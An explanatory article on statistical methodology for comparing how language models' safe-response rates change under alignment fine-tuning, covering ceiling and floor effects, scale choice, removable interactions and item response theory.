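# Ceiling and floor effects in comparing alignment fine-tuning across base models

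## What is being compared, and why does the starting score matter?

A ceiling effect is the loss of measurable change that occurs when scores are close to the highest value a test allows. A floor effect is the same loss near the lowest value. For example, most preschool children would score at or near the bottom of an adult intelligence test, so the test would hardly distinguish between them. Both effects arise in AI safety research when researchers compare how well several language models respond to the same training, because the models seldom start with the same score. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) gave four popular models largely the same training. Before this training, the models gave safe responses to 94%, 92%, 84% and 55% of a set of harmful requests, so the safest could improve by at most 6 percentage points and the least safe by at most 45.

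### Starting models and interventions

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. A model with no other training reproduces the patterns in that text, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, traces much of the misinformation and toxicity in such models' output to this. Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. Many developers then add preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected.

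Preference tuning has two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to update the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains. These later stages use far less data than pretraining. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, compared with roughly 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts for one of its post-trained versions.

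Alignment fine-tuning is post-training that aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, for instance by declining to help with fraud while still answering harmless questions about banking. It uses the techniques above with different data. A study of alignment fine-tuning measures the effect of an intervention (the training or prompting being tested) on a starting model (the model before the intervention).

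Many papers call the starting model the "base model", an ambiguous term. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests for language models, uses it for models with pretraining only. Taraghi and colleagues use it for instruction-tuned models, some of which had already received safety training. Their starting scores reflect that earlier training. Llama started at 94%, after Meta had filtered unsafe content out of its pretraining data and tuned it for safety in two stages. Mistral AI's model, which has no moderation mechanism according to the company's documentation, started at 55%.

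### From responses to a rate

A safety test consists of items, each of which is a prompt and a rule for scoring the response. Taraghi and colleagues used 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories such as malware, fraud and privacy violation. Each model answered every prompt once per evaluation, and a judge then labelled each response safe or unsafe. A judge can be a person, a simple program or another language model. Taraghi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained to classify content. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 0 or 1.

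If a safe response is scored 1 and any other response 0, the safe rate is the sum of the scores divided by the number of items. Llama's 93.94% corresponds to 310 safe responses out of 330, and Mistral's 55.15% to 182. Llama was already at 100% in five of the eleven categories, so it had no room to improve in those.

Other researchers report how often a model misbehaves instead of how often it is safe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, reported the percentage of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, reported the share of responses that a judge flagged as harmful. On any one test with one judge, the misbehaviour rate is one minus the safe rate, so a model that is safe on 97% of items misbehaves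 on 3%. A safe rate of 100% is a misbehaviour rate of zero, so a ceiling on the first is a floor on the second. Switching between the two rates reverses the sign of a change but doesn't affect its size.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, also has a floor. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is a developer's public account of how it tested a model), Anthropic reports a 0% over-refusal rate without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's conversation, so no intervention could lower the rate on that test.

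### The effect on one model, and the difference between two

The effect of an intervention on one model is the rate after it minus the rate before it:

effect = safe rate after − safe rate before

Suppose that two models, A and B, receive the same alignment fine-tuning and take the same test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe rate before | 60% | 90% |
| Safe rate after | 80% | 97% |
| Effect, in percentage points | +20 | +7 |
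| Largest possible gain, in percentage points | 40 | 10 |
| Misbehaviour rate before | 40% | 10% |
| Misbehaviour rate after | 20% | 3% |

We compare the models by subtracting one effect from the other, which gives (80 − 60) − (97 − 90) = 13 percentage points in A's favour. Statisticians call this difference between differences an interaction. For two medical treatments, *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the interaction as p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, where the terms are the response rates of patients who received both treatments, only the first, only the second, and neither, in that order. A value of zero means no interaction on this scale. In the model comparison, the intervention replaces one treatment and the identity of the model replaces the other.

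Epidemiologists use the term "effect measure modification" when the effect of one exposure differs across levels of another variable. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* distinguishes this from interaction, which concerns the joint effect of two exposures. Strictly, effect measure modification is the better term here, because experimenters apply fine-tuning to a base model but don't assign the model its identity. The arithmetic is the same for both, and "interaction" is the more familiar word.

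The 13-point difference in gains is hard to interpret because B could not have gained more than 10 points. A model's headroom is the distance between its starting score and the limit towards which the intervention pushes that score. Even if the training had made B flawless, A's gain would still have been 10 points larger. Whenever A gains more than 10 points, it ranks first by raw change regardless of what the training does to B.

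Taraghi and colleagues subtract each model's starting score, which removes differences in starting level but not the differences in headroom that come with them. Their claim that this isolates the impact of fine-tuning from initial differences in alignment is therefore only partly right.

Anthropic's figures show how tight the limit has become for current models. The company tested several of them on harmful requests in seven languages, with no system prompt and then with the one from its consumer product, claude.ai. With the prompt, Claude Fable 5.1's harmless response rate rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, a gain of 4.86 points. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 started between 96.34% and 96.94% and gained 2.2 to 2.6 points. None of those three could have matched Fable 5.1's gain even by reaching 100%. (The prompt may have differed from one model to another, so the comparison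 is rough in any case.)

Headroom also depends on the direction of change. If an intervention lowers the safe rate, B can fall 90 points and A only 60. Fine-tuning with no safety purpose can move the rate either way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics and reading comprehension. Only a small Qwen model ended safer than it began, and it had started with a high rate of harmful responses. Something in that model may have made it respond well, but it also had more room to improve, and we cannot tell these explanations apart using only the raw changes.

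### Three meanings of "better"

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a medical comparison. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Saying that the first number is larger is a description. Saying that the new treatment would also do better among patients outside the trial is an inference from a sample to a population. Calling the new treatment superior is a further step, an evaluation that holds only if three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects, cost and other relevant factors. "Model A responded better to the training" is also an evaluation. It can mean at least three things, which do not all favour the same model.

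One reading is that the model is safer after fine-tuning. On that reading, B does better, 97% to 80%. A company choosing which model to put in a product needs this answer and doesn't need to know the size of the change. Taraghi and colleagues warn that a larger positive change need not mean a better final score.

A policymaker deciding where to require or pay for an intervention cares instead about how much harm it prevents. *Quantification of Treatment Effect Modification on Both an Additive and Multiplicative Scale*, a medical paper, argues that clinicians and policymakers should aim for the largest absolute reduction in risk because they want to prevent as many deaths as possible. By that standard, the training does more good in A, where it prevents 20 unsafe responses per hundred harmful requests, than in B, where it prevents 7. The ceiling does not distort this result, because a model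 that rarely misbehaved had little harm to prevent. But if B receives ten times as many harmful requests as A, the training prevents three and a half times as many unsafe responses in B. The comparison also depends on the test items resembling the requests people actually make.

Researchers who study mechanisms usually want to know which model's underlying tendency to respond safely changed more in training. The table does not settle this, because A gained more points but its misbehaviour rate only halved, while B's fell by 70%. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, describes the same split in medicine, where absolute differences suit public health but a question about mechanism may call for another scale. For a factor with two levels, even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale. The model's underlying tendency, or latent propensity, is not directly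 observable, since its safe rate also depends on the difficulty of the test items.

Studies of several models tend to measure what the policymaker needs but present their conclusions as answers to the researcher's question. Taraghi and colleagues describe Llama as stable and Mistral as volatile. Across its fine-tuned versions, the change in Mistral's safe rate had a standard deviation of 14.8 points, against 5.8 for Qwen. Mistral started at 55%, which left room for large changes in either direction, so some of that spread may come from its starting score. The arithmetic limit cannot explain all of Llama's stability, though, because Llama started at 94% and lost few points even though it had plenty of room to fall.

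### Matched pairs, and too few of them

A fine-tuned model and its starting model form a matched pair. They share an architecture and a pretraining history and answer the same items, so subtracting one model's rate from the other's removes the effect of what they share. When developers release a model after each stage of training, researchers can form a pair at every step. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2 this way from the pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning.

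Each test item is also compared before and after fine-tuning. It is safe both times, unsafe both times, newly safe or newly unsafe. The effect is the number of newly safe items minus the number of newly unsafe ones, divided by the total. On a test of 100 items, B's rise from 90 to 97 could mean that seven items became safe and none became unsafe, or that nine became safe and two became unsafe. Only items that the starting model failed can become newly safe. The number of these items is the headroom, which is 10 for B and 40 for A.

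Pairing makes the estimate of each model's effect more reliable, but it helps much less with the difference between two models' effects. Starting scores aren't assigned at random, so A and B may also differ in size, pretraining data and earlier safety training. When Llama and Mistral react differently to the same fine-tuning, their starting scores could explain it, but so could the safety training that Llama received and Mistral apparently did not.

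The studies also didn't choose their models at random. Taraghi and colleagues chose theirs by how often each family appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and limited the selection to instruction-tuned versions with 7 to 8 billion parameters that their software and hardware could handle. Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked two Llama models and two Qwen models, all small and open, because people fine-tune such models in practice. Both choices are sensible for readers who use these models, but they give little basis for generalizing to all models. Two models from one family may also well behave alike because of their common origin.

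These samples contain few base models, even though the data look plentiful. Taraghi and colleagues analysed 235 fine-tuned models in their main experiment, with 330 safety prompts for each, and all 235 descend from four starting models. More prompts and repeated runs would measure those four more precisely, but a claim such as "models that start lower gain more" would still be based on four starting points.

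## Why do different measures of change rank the same models differently?

In the running example, model A's safe rate rose from 60% to 80% and model B's rose from 90% to 97%. A gained more percentage points, but B's misbehaviour fell by a larger proportion. Common measures of change therefore rank the two models differently, so we have to choose a measure before we can say which model changed more.

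### Five measures

Let p₀ be a model's safe rate before training and p₁ its safe rate afterwards, both written as fractions.

- Raw difference: p₁ − p₀
- Relative change: (p₁ − p₀) / p₀
- Share of headroom closed: (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)
- Odds ratio: [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]
- Log-odds change: ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The share of headroom closed, which education researchers call the normalised gain, is the gain divided by the largest possible gain. Odds are the number of safe responses for each unsafe one, so a safe rate of 80% means odds of 4. The odds ratio is the odds after training divided by the odds before, and the log-odds change is the natural logarithm of that ratio.

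| | Model A (60% to 80%) | Model B (90% to 97%) | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 20 points | 7 points | A |
| Relative change in safe rate | 33% | 8% | A |
| Share of headroom closed | 50% | 70% | B |
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 3.59 | B |
| Log-odds change | 0.98 | 1.28 | B |

The measures produce different rankings because they differ in how they weight a percentage point at different parts of the scale. The raw difference weights all points equally. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 60% to 61% counts for 0.04 and a rise from 97% to 98% counts for 0.42, about ten times as much.

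Relative change is the least dependable of the five measures, because its ranking depends on which rate a researcher reports. A's safe rate rose by a larger proportion than B's (33% against 8%), but B's misbehaviour rate fell by a larger proportion than A's (70% against 50%). Two researchers could therefore report the "relative change" on the same data and rank the models in opposite orders. The proportional fall in the misbehaviour rate is also the share of headroom closed, since a model's headroom for becoming safer is its misbehaviour rate. The log-odds change doesn't have this problem, because switching from the safe rate to the misbehaviour rate reverses its sign but doesn't change its size.

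### Where headroom and log-odds part

In the first pair, headroom and log-odds both favour the model that started higher, but the two measures don't always agree. Suppose training takes model C from 20% to 60% and model D from 90% to 95.5%.

| | Model C (20% to 60%) | Model D (90% to 95.5%) | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 40 points | 5.5 points | C |
| Relative change in safe rate | 200% | 6% | C |
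| Share of headroom closed | 50% | 55% | D |
| Odds ratio | 6.00 | 2.36 | C |
| Log-odds change | 1.79 | 0.86 | C |

We can see why by splitting the log-odds change into two parts:

log-odds change = ln(p₁ / p₀) + ln[(1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)]

The first part measures how much the safe rate grew, and the second how much the misbehaviour rate shrank. C tripled its safe rate, which contributes 1.10, and halved its misbehaviour rate, which contributes 0.69. For D the two parts are 0.06 and 0.80. The share of headroom closed depends only on the second part, so it leaves out C's tripling. For a model that starts at 90%, the first part can't exceed 0.11, so the two measures nearly always agree on high-scoring models. They can rank models differently when one of them starts low.

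Headroom measures are also asymmetric. (EMERGE, a benchmark for harmful fine-tuning, uses one.) Suppose a researcher divides each change in misbehaviour rate by the room above the starting rate. A model whose rate rises from 0.7 to 1 scores (1 − 0.7) / 0.3 = 1, the highest possible score. A model whose rate falls from 0.7 to 0 scores (0 − 0.7) / 0.3 = −2.33. From a starting rate of 0.9, the lowest possible score is −9, so one large fall can dominate an average over several models.

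Dividing each fall by the room below the starting rate sets the minimum score at −100%, but a change and its reversal then do not cancel. A rise from 0.7 to 0.8 scores +33%, and the return to 0.7 scores −12.5%. In log-odds, the two changes are +0.54 and −0.54.

Log-odds are also flawed, because they are infinite at 0% and 100%. In the experiments of Taraghi and colleagues, Llama started at 100% in five categories of 30 prompts each, so its starting log-odds in those categories were infinite. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the counts of safe and unsafe responses. For a perfect score on 30 prompts, adding a half gives log-odds of 4.11 and adding a tenth gives 5.71, so the result depends partly on the constant the analyst chooses.

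### Removable differences

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) showed that this problem extends well beyond the five formulas. The paper is about psychology experiments on memory, which measure how often people recall something correctly, although researchers usually want to know about the information stored in memory. In Loftus's hypothetical experiment, people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. Recall declines in both conditions but more in the second, so a researcher might conclude that people forget faster in the second.

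Whether this is true depends on how the quality of the stored information translates into the probability of recall. Loftus drew four possible curves, all with better information leading to better recall, and applied them to the same four data points. On two of the curves, forgetting was indeed faster in the second condition. On another it was equally fast in both, and on the last it was slower in the second.

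*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example, which it credits to Loftus. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the increase is from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is from 60 to 70.

In an alignment study, the safe rate corresponds to recall, and the model's latent propensity to respond safely corresponds to the stored information. Models A and B show the same effect as Loftus's curves, even when we use only scales that statisticians use routinely. The probit scale converts a rate into the point on a standard normal distribution below which that share of the distribution lies. On this scale, A rises from 0.25 to 0.84, a gain of 0.59, and B rises from 1.28 to 1.88, a gain of 0.60. A gains more in raw points, B gains more in log-odds, and their probit gains are almost equal.

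A difference between two effects is removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it disappear. A change of scale preserves order if a higher rate always receives a higher number. The difference between A and B is removable because A's rise from 60% to 80% doesn't overlap with B's rise from 90% to 97%, which lets us stretch either range without changing the other. If we give the rates 60%, 80%, 90% and 97% the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, both models gain 1. If we change the last value to 10, B gains eight times as much as A.

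### What survives every change of scale

Some comparisons can't be undone in this way. Suppose that A starts lower than B and finishes higher, so that a₀ < b₀ and a₁ > b₁, and let f be any increasing function. Rearranging the difference between the two gains shows that

[f(a₁) − f(a₀)] − [f(b₁) − f(b₀)] = [f(a₁) − f(b₁)] + [f(b₀) − f(a₀)]

Both brackets on the right are positive because f preserves order, so A gained more than B on every increasing scale. This happens because the range of scores B rose through lies entirely within the range A rose through. Similarly, if two models start at the same score, the one that finishes higher gained more on every such scale.

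If training had taken A from 60% to 98%, A would have gained more than B on any scale. If it had taken A only to 92%, A would still have led on all five measures (for example, by 32 points to 7, and by 2.04 to 1.28 in log-odds). But that difference is removable, because B's climb from 92% to 97% lies outside A's range, and a scale that stretched that climb enough would put B ahead. Agreement among the popular measures is good evidence that one model changed more, but not proof.

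Changes in opposite directions also keep their opposite signs under every increasing transformation f. If A became safer and B less safe, then f(a₁) − f(a₀) is positive and f(b₁) − f(b₀) is negative.

Psychologists use "crossover" for two patterns. In the first, one model starts with a lower safe rate than the other and finishes with a higher one, so the lines cross when we plot safe rate against time with one line for each model. In the second, the models move in opposite directions, so the lines cross when we put the models on the horizontal axis and draw one line for "before" and one for "after". Loftus's rule is that only crossovers can be interpreted without knowing the scale.

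When two models both improve, their four before-and-after scores can fall in six orders. In two of these, one model starts below the other and finishes above it. In the other four, an order-preserving rescaling of the scores can remove the difference between the models' gains. Ceilings make these four orders more likely, because when one model finishes near 100%, another has little room to finish above it.

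In the Anthropic figures from the previous section, Claude Fable 5.1 started below the three other models but reached 99.53% with the system prompt, while they finished between about 98.5% and 99.5%. Its larger gain is therefore not an artefact of the percentage scale, although differences of a few tenths of a point between final scores could be due to chance.

Even a difference that appears on every scale may come from the models' starting scores. Suppose that training on school mathematics moves every model towards a safe rate of 80%. A model that starts at 60% will become safer, and one that starts at 90% will become less safe. The models change in opposite directions on any scale, but only because they started at different scores. This could be why only the small Qwen model became safer in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

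Partial knowledge of the scale can settle more cases. Loftus considers curves that rise steeply at first and then level off. An S-shaped curve does this above its midpoint, so the assumption is plausible for models that all score well over 50%. When the curve is leveling off, each further point requires a larger change in propensity. If the model that started higher also gained at least as many raw points, its propensity must have risen more. The comparison remains ambiguous only when the model that started lower gains more points, which is also the pattern that a ceiling produces. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped doesn't help when models are spread over the whole range, because the curve steepens in its lower half and flattens in its upper half.

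Researchers can use a further test, which Loftus takes from measurement theory, when a study has at least three models and three stages of training. The numbers below are from one of his examples, with models and stages replacing his abstract factors.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Model Q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Model R | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

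Every model improves at every stage, and R always scores higher than Q, which always scores higher than P. Suppose that on some increasing scale each stage had the same effect on all three models, so that each score was a value for the model plus a value for the stage. R's score at stage 2 is higher than Q's at stage 3, so R + stage 2 > Q + stage 3. Q's score at stage 1 is higher than P's at stage 2, so Q + stage 1 > P + stage 2. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the common terms gives R + stage 1 > P + stage 3. But R's score at stage 1 (0.50) is lower than P's at stage 3 (0.55). No increasing scale can therefore make the effects equal, so the models responded differently whichever such scale is used. (If P had finished at 0.40, some scale would have removed the difference.) The test doesn't identify which model responded most.

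### One scale for both models

The proof for a model that starts lower and finishes higher applies the same function f to both models, so it assumes that two models with the same propensity would get the same safe rate. This assumption can fail if a judge mistakes one model's cautious style for safety, or if one model's earlier training included the test prompts. A lower starting score would then not imply a lower propensity, and the proof would no longer support the comparison.

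Comparing two models needs weaker assumptions when one model's safe rate rises after training and the other's falls. The relationship between propensity and safe rate can differ between models, as long as each model's safe rate rises with its propensity in the same way before and after training. Even this assumption can fail if training changes how a model phrases its answers and the judge reacts to the phrasing.

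The score must also reflect a single underlying propensity, an assumption that Wagenmakers and colleagues state explicitly for psychology. If training makes a model better at refusing to help with fraud but worse at refusing to help with malware, no single number describes the change on any scale.

The limits of the test cause another difficulty, which Loftus sets aside in a footnote by assuming that no true rate is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose that A goes from 60% to 100% and B from 90% to 100%. B's propensity may have risen much further than A's, because the test can't tell propensities apart at 100%. So we can't conclude that A gained more on every scale, even though it started lower and finished level. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, warn against trusting lines that touch for this reason. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline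 nonremovable" and add that tests have little power to detect small differences near a limit. To be safe, we should say that one model gained more only if it finishes strictly higher and the other finishes short of the limit.

### How often researchers overlook the problem

Wagenmakers and colleagues found few signs that psychologists had absorbed Loftus's argument after 33 years. None of the 14 popular statistics textbooks they examined mentions that a change of scale can remove some interactions. They also gave 100 people, mostly graduate students and professors, graphs of invented experiments. Each graph came with a conclusion about an underlying process, such as long-term memory, and the participants said whether they agreed. Only four of the 100 recognised that the interaction was removable, even though some participants were attending a seminar on formal models in psychology.

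The researchers then went through all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*. These reported 66 statistically significant interactions between two factors with two levels each. Four were clearly nonremovable, 20 were removable and 42 were borderline. None of the articles cited Loftus.

These counts come from one journal in one year, and the researchers had to classify 31 of the 66 interactions by eye because the articles left out the necessary tests. They also found it hard to judge how far each article relied on its interaction. The review therefore shows that ambiguous results are very common, but not how many of them led to false conclusions. Comparisons of young and old adults resemble comparisons of language models in one important way, since the groups in both differ before the experiment begins.

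One reason for the neglect may be that, until recently, researchers had no statistical test for whether an interaction in noisy data was removable. Dunn and Anderson (2024) supply one in *The monotonic linear model* and argue that the lack of such a test had greatly limited the use of Loftus's ideas.

### The smallest of three effects

Garcia-Marques and colleagues found a simple way to recognise removable differences. An experiment with two models and two times of testing has three effects: the overall effect of training, the overall difference between the models, and the interaction. They show that the smallest of the three is always removable.

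For A and B, we can put the three on a common footing as follows.

- Training: the two gains added together, 20 + 7 = 27
- Model: B's lead before training plus its lead afterwards, 30 + 17 = 47
- Interaction: the difference between the gains, 20 − 7 = 13

The interaction is the smallest of the three values, so it is removable. If A had finished at 98%, the values would be 45, 29 and 31. The interaction would no longer be the smallest, and which model was safer on average would depend on the scale. In an appendix, Geoffrey Iverson proves the general result by sorting all 24 orders of four means into three groups of eight. The interaction is removable in one group, and an overall effect is removable in each of the other two.

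Large starting differences therefore make interactions hard to interpret. The further apart two models start, the larger the overall difference between them, and the larger an interaction must be to avoid being the smallest effect. A study that includes both very safe and very unsafe starting models is less likely than one with similar models to produce a comparison that holds on every scale, even though it may look more informative.

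Garcia-Marques and colleagues also extend the argument to outcomes that need no rescaling. In their imagined 5 km race, runners register either one week or three months ahead and run either alone or with a friend. Registering early adds two training runs a week and having a friend adds one, and these two effects don't interact. But extra training has diminishing returns, so the finishing times are 30, 25, 23 and 22 minutes for two, three, four and five runs a week. A friend therefore appears to help late registrants by five minutes and early registrants by only one. Time in minutes is a valid measure, and the interaction arises because the amount of training, which isn't measured, has a nonlinear effect on finishing time.

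The same could happen in a language model even if we could observe its propensity directly. Fine-tuning might strengthen an internal feature by the same amount in two models, but further increases might affect behaviour less once the feature is already strong. The model that started with the stronger feature would then change its behaviour less, even though training altered both models equally. Researchers can correct for a curved scale if they know about it, but they may not know that this intermediate step exists.

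### How often raw scores produce false interactions

In *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) used simulations to measure how often the wrong scale leads to a false finding. They generated yes-or-no outcomes from two variables that each shifted the log-odds but did not interact. They then analysed the data with logistic regression, which works in log-odds and so matches how they had made the data, and with linear regression, which works in raw proportions. They simulated 10,000 data sets for each combination of settings, with 250 to 1,000 observations in each data set.

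Logistic regression falsely detected an interaction about 5% of the time, the error rate the test is designed to allow. Linear regression also did well when about half of the outcomes were positive. But when both variables had strong effects and more than 75% of outcomes were positive, linear regression produced too many false interactions at every sample size. Larger samples made this worse because they shrink the margin of error but not the bias, so the bias is more likely to look like a real effect. With weaker effects, the problem was milder in small samples.

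Aligned models tend to have safe rates in the range where raw gains are distorted. In the study by Taraghi and colleagues, three of the four starting models had safe rates above 75%. Suppose that training raises the log-odds of a safe response by exactly 1 for both A and B. A goes from 60% to 80.3% and B from 90% to 96.1%. The raw gains are 20.3 and 6.1 points, almost the same as in the running example, even though the log-odds gains are equal. If responses are independent, a standard test on the raw rates would show a significant interaction in about half of all experiments with 100 prompts, and in about 95% of those with 330 prompts, the number Taraghi and colleagues used.

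Other simulations give similarly high rates of false interactions. In the slides *All Interactions Are Wrong (?)*, Toffalini simulates response times for two groups of people under two conditions, where the effects multiply and don't interact. An analysis that assumes the effects add finds a false interaction in 76.9% of cases, against 3.5% for the correct analysis. According to *Interacting With Curves*, a paper on interactions between variables with nonlinear effects, the rate can reach 100% in realistic situations.

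Domingue and colleagues also cite a study of depression in the UK Biobank, a large health database, that tested whether genetic risk matters more for people who report past trauma. The interaction between genetic risk and reported trauma was significant in linear regression but not in logistic regression.

Floors and ceilings on continuous scores, such as a judge's rating from 1 to 10, can cause the same kind of error. Domingue and colleagues simulated scores with a floor and found that linear regression produced many false interactions when the floor hid a sizeable share of the data. Using a statistical model that allows for the floor brought the error rate back to normal. They had no such remedy for scores whose scale had been stretched in an unknown way, because an analyst can't specify the right model without knowing how the scale was stretched.

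Domingue and colleagues could call the interactions "false" because they had decided in advance that the effects were equal in log-odds. The gap between 20.3 and 6.1 points is still a real difference in harm prevented.

### Which scale should we use?

One option is to use raw differences because they count harms. Loftus rejected this for psychology, writing that response probability "is not intrinsically interesting" and matters only for what it reveals about a theory. That may hold for memory research, where a forgotten word is only evidence about something else, but it applies much less to safety research, where researchers want to prevent the unsafe response itself. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept this use of raw scores. They agreed with a reviewer's objection that it is useful to know that older people forget more over a week than younger people, but said that problems arise when someone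 extends the result to the underlying process. Raw differences therefore suit the policymaker's question from the previous section, but they give no support to the claim that A was more receptive to the training.

Researchers who ask about receptiveness often prefer log-odds. Log-odds treat safe and unsafe responses symmetrically, allow an effect of any size from any starting point, and are used in the basic models of item response theory. But these advantages don't show that log-odds are the true scale for a model's propensity. Wagenmakers and colleagues make the same objection to psychologists who apply the logit transformation to proportions. Finding equal effects in log-odds doesn't make an unequal result on another plausible scale less valid.

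The probit scale is the obvious alternative to log-odds, and the two curves are so similar that researchers can rarely tell from data which one is correct. In another of Toffalini's simulations, the effects were equal on the probit scale, but analyzing them in log-odds produced a false interaction 22.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% when the analysis used the probit scale. Log-odds correct most of the distortion from ceilings, but they can still create false differences.

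A third view is that no scale is privileged. Wagenmakers and colleagues argue that even a good theory of the underlying process only moves the problem down a level. For example, response times may reflect how quickly the brain gathers evidence, but that speed depends on the firing of neurons, which depends on chemistry. Each level has its own scale, and effects that are equal at one level may be unequal at the next.

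Grossmann (2025), in *The Problem with Interactions*, shows how much the choice of scale can matter. In one example, three of four groups have success rates of 60%, 30% and 80%. The rate in the fourth group that would mean no interaction is 50% if effects add, 40% if they multiply, 53.3% in log-odds and 52.5% on the probit scale. With enough data, a result that counts as no interaction on one scale is a significant interaction on another.

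A went from 60% to 80%. To show an equal response, B would have had to finish at 95% measured by headroom closed, 96% in log-odds, or 96.9% on the probit scale. In raw points, B would have had to finish at 110%, which is impossible. This is the best reason not to use raw points to judge how receptive a model is.

The third view is right about what can be proved, but applying it strictly would leave researchers with very little to say, since only four of the 66 interactions in the psychology review were clearly nonremovable. As a practical compromise, Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest trying several plausible scales and checking whether the result holds on all of them. Von Hippel and Schuetze (2025), in *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, likewise recommend checking whether a difference in effects survives a change of model or measure. This caution is justified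 because, across four large projects that repeated published studies in psychology, economics and other social sciences, only one in five interactions replicated, compared with half of main effects. Small samples and chance probably account for much of this, so the choice of scale can't explain all of it.

By this standard, there is no reason to call either A or B more receptive, because A leads B in raw points, trails it in log-odds and ties with it on the probit scale. It is reasonable to conclude that C changed more than D, because C leads in raw points, in log-odds and on the probit scale (1.09 against 0.41). Only the share of headroom closed favours D, by 55% to 50%, and that measure doesn't reflect the tripling of C's safe rate. However, a developer who wants to know what proportion of the harm each model lost should still prefer D.

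## How does item response theory separate a model from its test?

Changing the test items can reorder two models' gains, just as changing the scale can, because a safe rate depends on both the model's propensity to respond safely and the difficulty of the prompts. The same model might respond safely to 95% of blunt requests for malware but only 60% of requests that disguise their purpose. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists began to develop in the 1950s for scoring educational tests, uses the pattern of answers to estimate a separate number for each test-taker and each question.

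### The Rasch model

The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model. It gives each language model a latent propensity θ and each item a difficulty b, and it assumes that

P(safe) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ reverses the log-odds transformation, so the log-odds of a safe response are θ − b. A model whose propensity equals an item's difficulty responds safely half the time. This rises to 73% when its propensity is 1 logit above the difficulty and 95% when it is 3 logits above.

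If training moves a model's ability from θ₀ to θ₁, its log-odds on any item of difficulty b change by (θ₁ − b) − (θ₀ − b) = θ₁ − θ₀. The difficulty cancels, which is how the Rasch model separates the language model from the test.

The same cancellation gives a quick estimate of the gain from matched responses. Take only the items on which the model's responses before and after training differ. For an item of any difficulty, the chance that it is newly safe divided by the chance that it is newly unsafe is

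[P₁(1 − P₀)] / [P₀(1 − P₁)] = e^(θ₁ − θ₀)

The logarithm of the ratio of newly safe to newly unsafe items therefore estimates the latent gain. If Model B's rise from 90 to 97 safe responses out of 100 came from nine newly safe items and two newly unsafe ones, the estimated gain would be ln(9/2) = 1.50 logits, with a standard error of about 0.8. If the same rise came from seven newly safe items and no newly unsafe ones, the estimate would be infinite.

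This calculation assumes local independence, meaning that once we know θ and b, a model's response to one item doesn't help predict its response to another. Near-duplicate prompts violate this assumption. A fine-tuned model that repeats its starting model's answers word for word also violates it, because its answers add no evidence.

### Discrimination, guessing and feasibility

The Rasch model also assumes that every item separates safer from less safe models equally sharply. The two-parameter logistic model drops this assumption by adding a discrimination, a:

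P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

When an item's discrimination (a) is 1, a model that is 1 logit above the item's difficulty responds safely 73% of the time, and a model that is 1 logit below it does so 27% of the time. When a is 2, these rates are 88% and 12%.

Real items differ in discrimination. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, reported how strongly single items correlated with total scores for 3,805 people on five tests, and the spread of the correlations was about five times what chance would produce. Discrimination also affects scoring. Under the Rasch model, two language models with the same number of safe responses on the same items get the same θ. Under the two-parameter model, each safe response counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. In an extreme example from Birnbaum, two items have a discrimination of 100 and two have a discrimination of 1, so a test-taker who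 passes one high-discrimination item ranks above another who passes only the two low-discrimination items.

Both formulas let the probability run all the way from 0 to 1. On a multiple-choice test, however, someone who knows nothing still gets some answers right. The three-parameter model allows for this with a guessing rate c, the lowest probability an item permits. The four-parameter model adds an upper limit d for items that even the best test-takers sometimes fail:

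P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

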